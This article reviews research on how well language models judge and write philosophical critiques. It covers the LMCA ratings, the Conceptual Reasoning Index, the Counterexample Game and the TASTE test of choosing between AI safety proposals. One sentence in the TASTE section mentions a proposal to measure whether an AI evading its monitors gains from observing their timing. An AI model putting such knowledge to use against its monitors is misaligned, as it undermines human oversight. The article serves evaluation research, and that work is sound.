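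Claude Opus 4 rated the same critique 0.9. The model wrote that premise 1 describes a belief. The critique fails for that reason, but the model went on to write that the premise smuggled in moral content and that this was a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues say this was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset but a fairly typical kind, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought.

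A better critique attacks premise 2. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. This is a claim about what people ought to do, so the argument already had an "ought" among its premises. The experts gave this critique scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to bridge the gap, and both have a centrality of 1. A test that checked only the critic's verdict would have given them equal credit. But an author who received only the first could easily rebut it and might then decide that the argument holds.

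### How well models judge critiques

In the 2025 experiments, models rated critiques, and the researchers checked whether each model ranked pairs of critiques of the same position in the same order as Emery Cooper did. The penalty for a wrong order was the difference between the two human scores, so a model lost much more for ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one than for misordering two mediocre ones.

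GPT-5 did best, with an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Since random ratings should get half of the comparisons wrong, GPT-5's loss corresponds to getting roughly 23% wrong, with larger differences weighted more heavily. GPT-4o, at 0.146, was not much better than random.

Absolute ratings were worse. Only a few frontier models had a lower squared error against the human scores than a rule that gave every critique the average score, a little over 0.3. Squared error penalizes extreme ratings heavily, so these results partly reflect overconfidence. Authors still have good reason to ignore a model's statement that an objection is "devastating" and ask it to rank several objections instead.

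Extra reasoning barely helped. Of ten models tested with and without it, six did better with it, three did worse and one did the same, and the differences were generally small compared with the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.1's score improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's worsened from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it does not carry over to this task. Showing a model some worked examples made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of its mistakes.

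Newer models are considerably better. By August 2026 the dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), had grown to 1,461 rated arguments against 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests. One checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for example that it never considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. The other has multiple-choice questions about decision theory. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the other two tests 20% each.

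Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on August 10, 2026, at 73.6, give or take 2.1. Developers have released newer models since then, so the record may well be higher now. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of slowing.

The estimated ceiling on the index is about 91. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts disagree with each other, so even an ideal judge would score about 85. If that judge scored 100 on the other two tests, its index score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91.

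The index probably overstates how close models are to the ceiling at judging arguments. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, so that test leaves little room for improvement. If Opus 5 also scored close to 100 on it, its weighted average on the other two tests was about 67, against a ceiling of about 89.

### From judging critiques to writing them

A model's LMCA score measures how well it judges existing critiques. An author usually wants a critic that can think of new ones, and a person can recognise a good objection without being able to invent it. Judging still helps, because an author could have a model write twenty objections and then rank them.

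Cooper and colleagues also describe a way to measure how well a model writes critiques. The model writes a new critique of a position that already has a few rated critiques, for example three. A second model sees the rating instructions and the rated critiques, then rates the new one. Cooper and colleagues say this produces fairly accurate ratings, but they have not yet added critique writing to the index.

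The 2025 paper provides some indirect evidence. Model-written critiques in its dataset were disproportionately weak, but they weren't a fair sample because the researchers had deliberately included many on which their best model judges disagreed. Raters also noticed that models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, then showed in the next sentences that they hadn't understood it. An author might still see the value of such a point, but raters sometimes disagreed about how much credit to give these critiques, because it is easy to read one's own better argument into a vague one.

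### The Counterexample Game

More direct evidence about writing comes from a standard exercise in philosophy, in which one person proposes a definition, another finds a counterexample, and the first revises the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models do this for 20 concepts, including friend, game, expert and lying. A philosopher wrote each starting definition. One copy of a model then produced a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and the cycle repeated.

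The starting definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". The model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and everyone who rated it thought it worked. Four of five human raters rejected a later counterexample, children's make-believe with no fixed rules, because they did not think this was a game. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists classify make-believe as play.

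The five human raters, Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy, judged 60 counterexamples that Opus 4.5 had written in early rounds. On average, they found 32% of them valid. Opus 4.5 rated the same counterexamples and found 60% valid.

If each person's verdict on each counterexample is counted separately, Opus accepted 84 of the 96 that a person accepted and 96 of the 204 that a person rejected. Its acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which is modest. Its rejections were much more informative, since people accepted only 12 of the 120 that it rejected. An author who asks a model to check its own counterexamples should perhaps trust its rejections but examine the ones it accepts further. Rejections may be less reliable in other settings. When GPT-5.4 filtered AI criticisms of scientific papers, about half of the points it removed were good.

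Drucker and Mahowald also ran longer chains, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Opus 4.5 judged the results.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Valid counterexamples | 48% | 9% |

The definitions became slightly more accurate in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. They turned into lists of special cases. Letting the models see all earlier counterexamples and repairs made no real difference.

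One likely cause is that the critic had to produce a counterexample in every round, however good the definition had become. The second model then had to repair faults that were mostly imaginary. The measured proportion of valid counterexamples is probably an overestimate, since Opus judges more leniently than people do.

The results are harder to interpret as a measure of how well models do philosophy. Nobody ran the same exercise with people, who might also have run out of good ideas after two rounds. Some philosophers think that concepts such as "game" have no exact definition, in which case repeatedly repairing a definition would never produce one. Two of the three models in the long chains were old by 2026. Opus 4.5 did better on its own, but its rate of valid counterexamples also fell, from 69% for the first to between 17% and 30% in the later rounds.

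Even so, the practical lesson seems sound. Someone who repeatedly asks a model for objections and adds a qualification for each one can end up with a thesis that has a dozen qualifications and is no closer to the truth. It would be better to stop after a couple of rounds, or at least to allow the critic to return no objections, and to reject bad counterexamples instead of accommodating them.

### Choosing between safety proposals

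Researchers also need criticism of plans. Before spending four months on a project, a researcher wants to know whether it is worth doing. A model that cannot tell good proposals from bad ones is unlikely to help with that decision, even if it finds particular mistakes.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One proposal was to measure whether an AI trying to evade its monitors would benefit from observing details of how they run, such as delays. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

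Fable 5 chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing, and Opus 5, which led the Conceptual Reasoning Index that month, scored near chance.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and if 19 models had all guessed, the best would be expected to score about 60%. There are some signs that Fable 5 did more than guess. It improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. Extra reasoning had barely helped models judge critiques in 2025, so this may be a real change. However, none of the other four models that Baig and colleagues tested this way improved in both settings.

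Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although their instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was correct on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions, and its overall score implies that it was correct on only a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs. As with debates, an author comparing two versions of a plan should therefore show them to a model in both orders, and could also leave out the brief.

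General ability does not seem to be enough for this task. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although it and Opus 5 were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Opus 5's skill at judging critiques does not seem to have transferred to this task either.

This may be because a reader can judge a critique mostly from the text, while a proposal's value also depends on how the experiments turn out and how much the results matter. Alternatively, the preferences of ten researchers may be a poor measure of which proposals are good.

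### Can a few raters set the standard?

TASTE reports that, before any discussion, two researchers who had scored the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher was strongly confident about after discussion, and it was higher still when the scores also differed by at least two points.

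The benchmark therefore covers the minority of cases on which experts mostly agree. This is sensible for a test, but an author will often want advice about the other cases, where an expert's opinion might be little better than chance.

The 77% is an estimate. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full. If each pair has a better proposal, and any two researchers are equally likely to pick it and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then also score about 87% on the benchmark. Errors in the answer key would explain only a small part of the gap between that and 60%.

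After analysing the discussions, the researchers attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to not knowing about earlier work. Larger shares came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave (23%) and from different views of importance, feasibility and novelty (21%). Talking can correct a misreading fairly quickly, but it may never settle the last two kinds of disagreement.

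A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong calculated that the raters had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The commenter had the same doubt about the models, which used few tokens and could not search the web.

LMCA's raters had more detailed instructions and agreed more closely. The next table compares three of them with GPT-5, the best model at the time. Each figure is the average distance from Emery Cooper's first ratings, combining the overall score with the other scales, and lower is better.

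| Second rater | Critiques rated | Second rater's distance | GPT-5's distance on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The people were clearly closer to each other than GPT-5 was to them, though not by a huge margin.

In a more careful check, four to six people rated 52 critiques independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Their ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 after it. Each person's own rating counts towards that average, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it was. The raters were told to change their minds only because of arguments, but such a long discussion may have led them to converge for other reasons too.

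Much of the improvement in ratings did not need discussion. After Emery Cooper rechecked most of her ratings alone, their distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best model judges' opinions as she rechecked, but felt they added little to the benefit of looking again. Authors might likewise reread an objection the next day, which takes little effort.

The best evidence for rating critiques instead of conclusions is a case where raters held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was true but largely agreed about how strong the critique was. Raters did not always agree about strength. According to one position, only active interference can make a person unfree. A critic replied that someone born without legs seems no freer to walk than someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Emery Cooper gave this critique an overall score of 0.35,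 while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The critique depends on an intuition, and people who do not share it will not find the critique strong.

In another case, the position was that the state should force every district to match the country's ethnic mix, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Some of the disagreement was about whether anyone who proposed such a policy would already have taken that right into account.

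Philosophers in the Counterexample Game agreed less, with kappa between pairs of raters ranging from 0.10 to 0.38. Opus 4.5's kappa with the majority verdict was 0.42, but this doesn't show that Opus was a better judge than the philosophers, because a majority verdict is a more stable target than one person's opinion. The three projects are hard to compare because they used different measures, although it seems plausible that LMCA's long instructions helped.

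Raters can also agree because they share an outlook. LMCA's raters work closely together and have similar interests, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more. A shared outlook could explain some of the agreement even in the Aunt Dahlia example. A defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 has moral implications only because Aunt Dahlia happens to have moral beliefs, and that a claim about the accuracy of someone's beliefs is not itself a moral claim. The three experts who gave the critique of that premise nearly full marks may have good answers to this reply, but their agreement alone doesn't refute it.

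Studies can draw on more raters if they use existing ratings. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. This avoids relying on ten people, but the reviewers scored finished papers, and a good idea can lead to an unsound paper.

For now, the ratings seem good enough to show that models are getting better at recognising criticism that these experts respect, and to identify plainly bad critiques. They are less precise in the middle of the scale, where the raters occasionally found no concrete reason for a modest disagreement, such as 0.4 against 0.6. To test whether scores depend on the rater's own school, philosophers from opposing schools could rate critiques of each other's positions.
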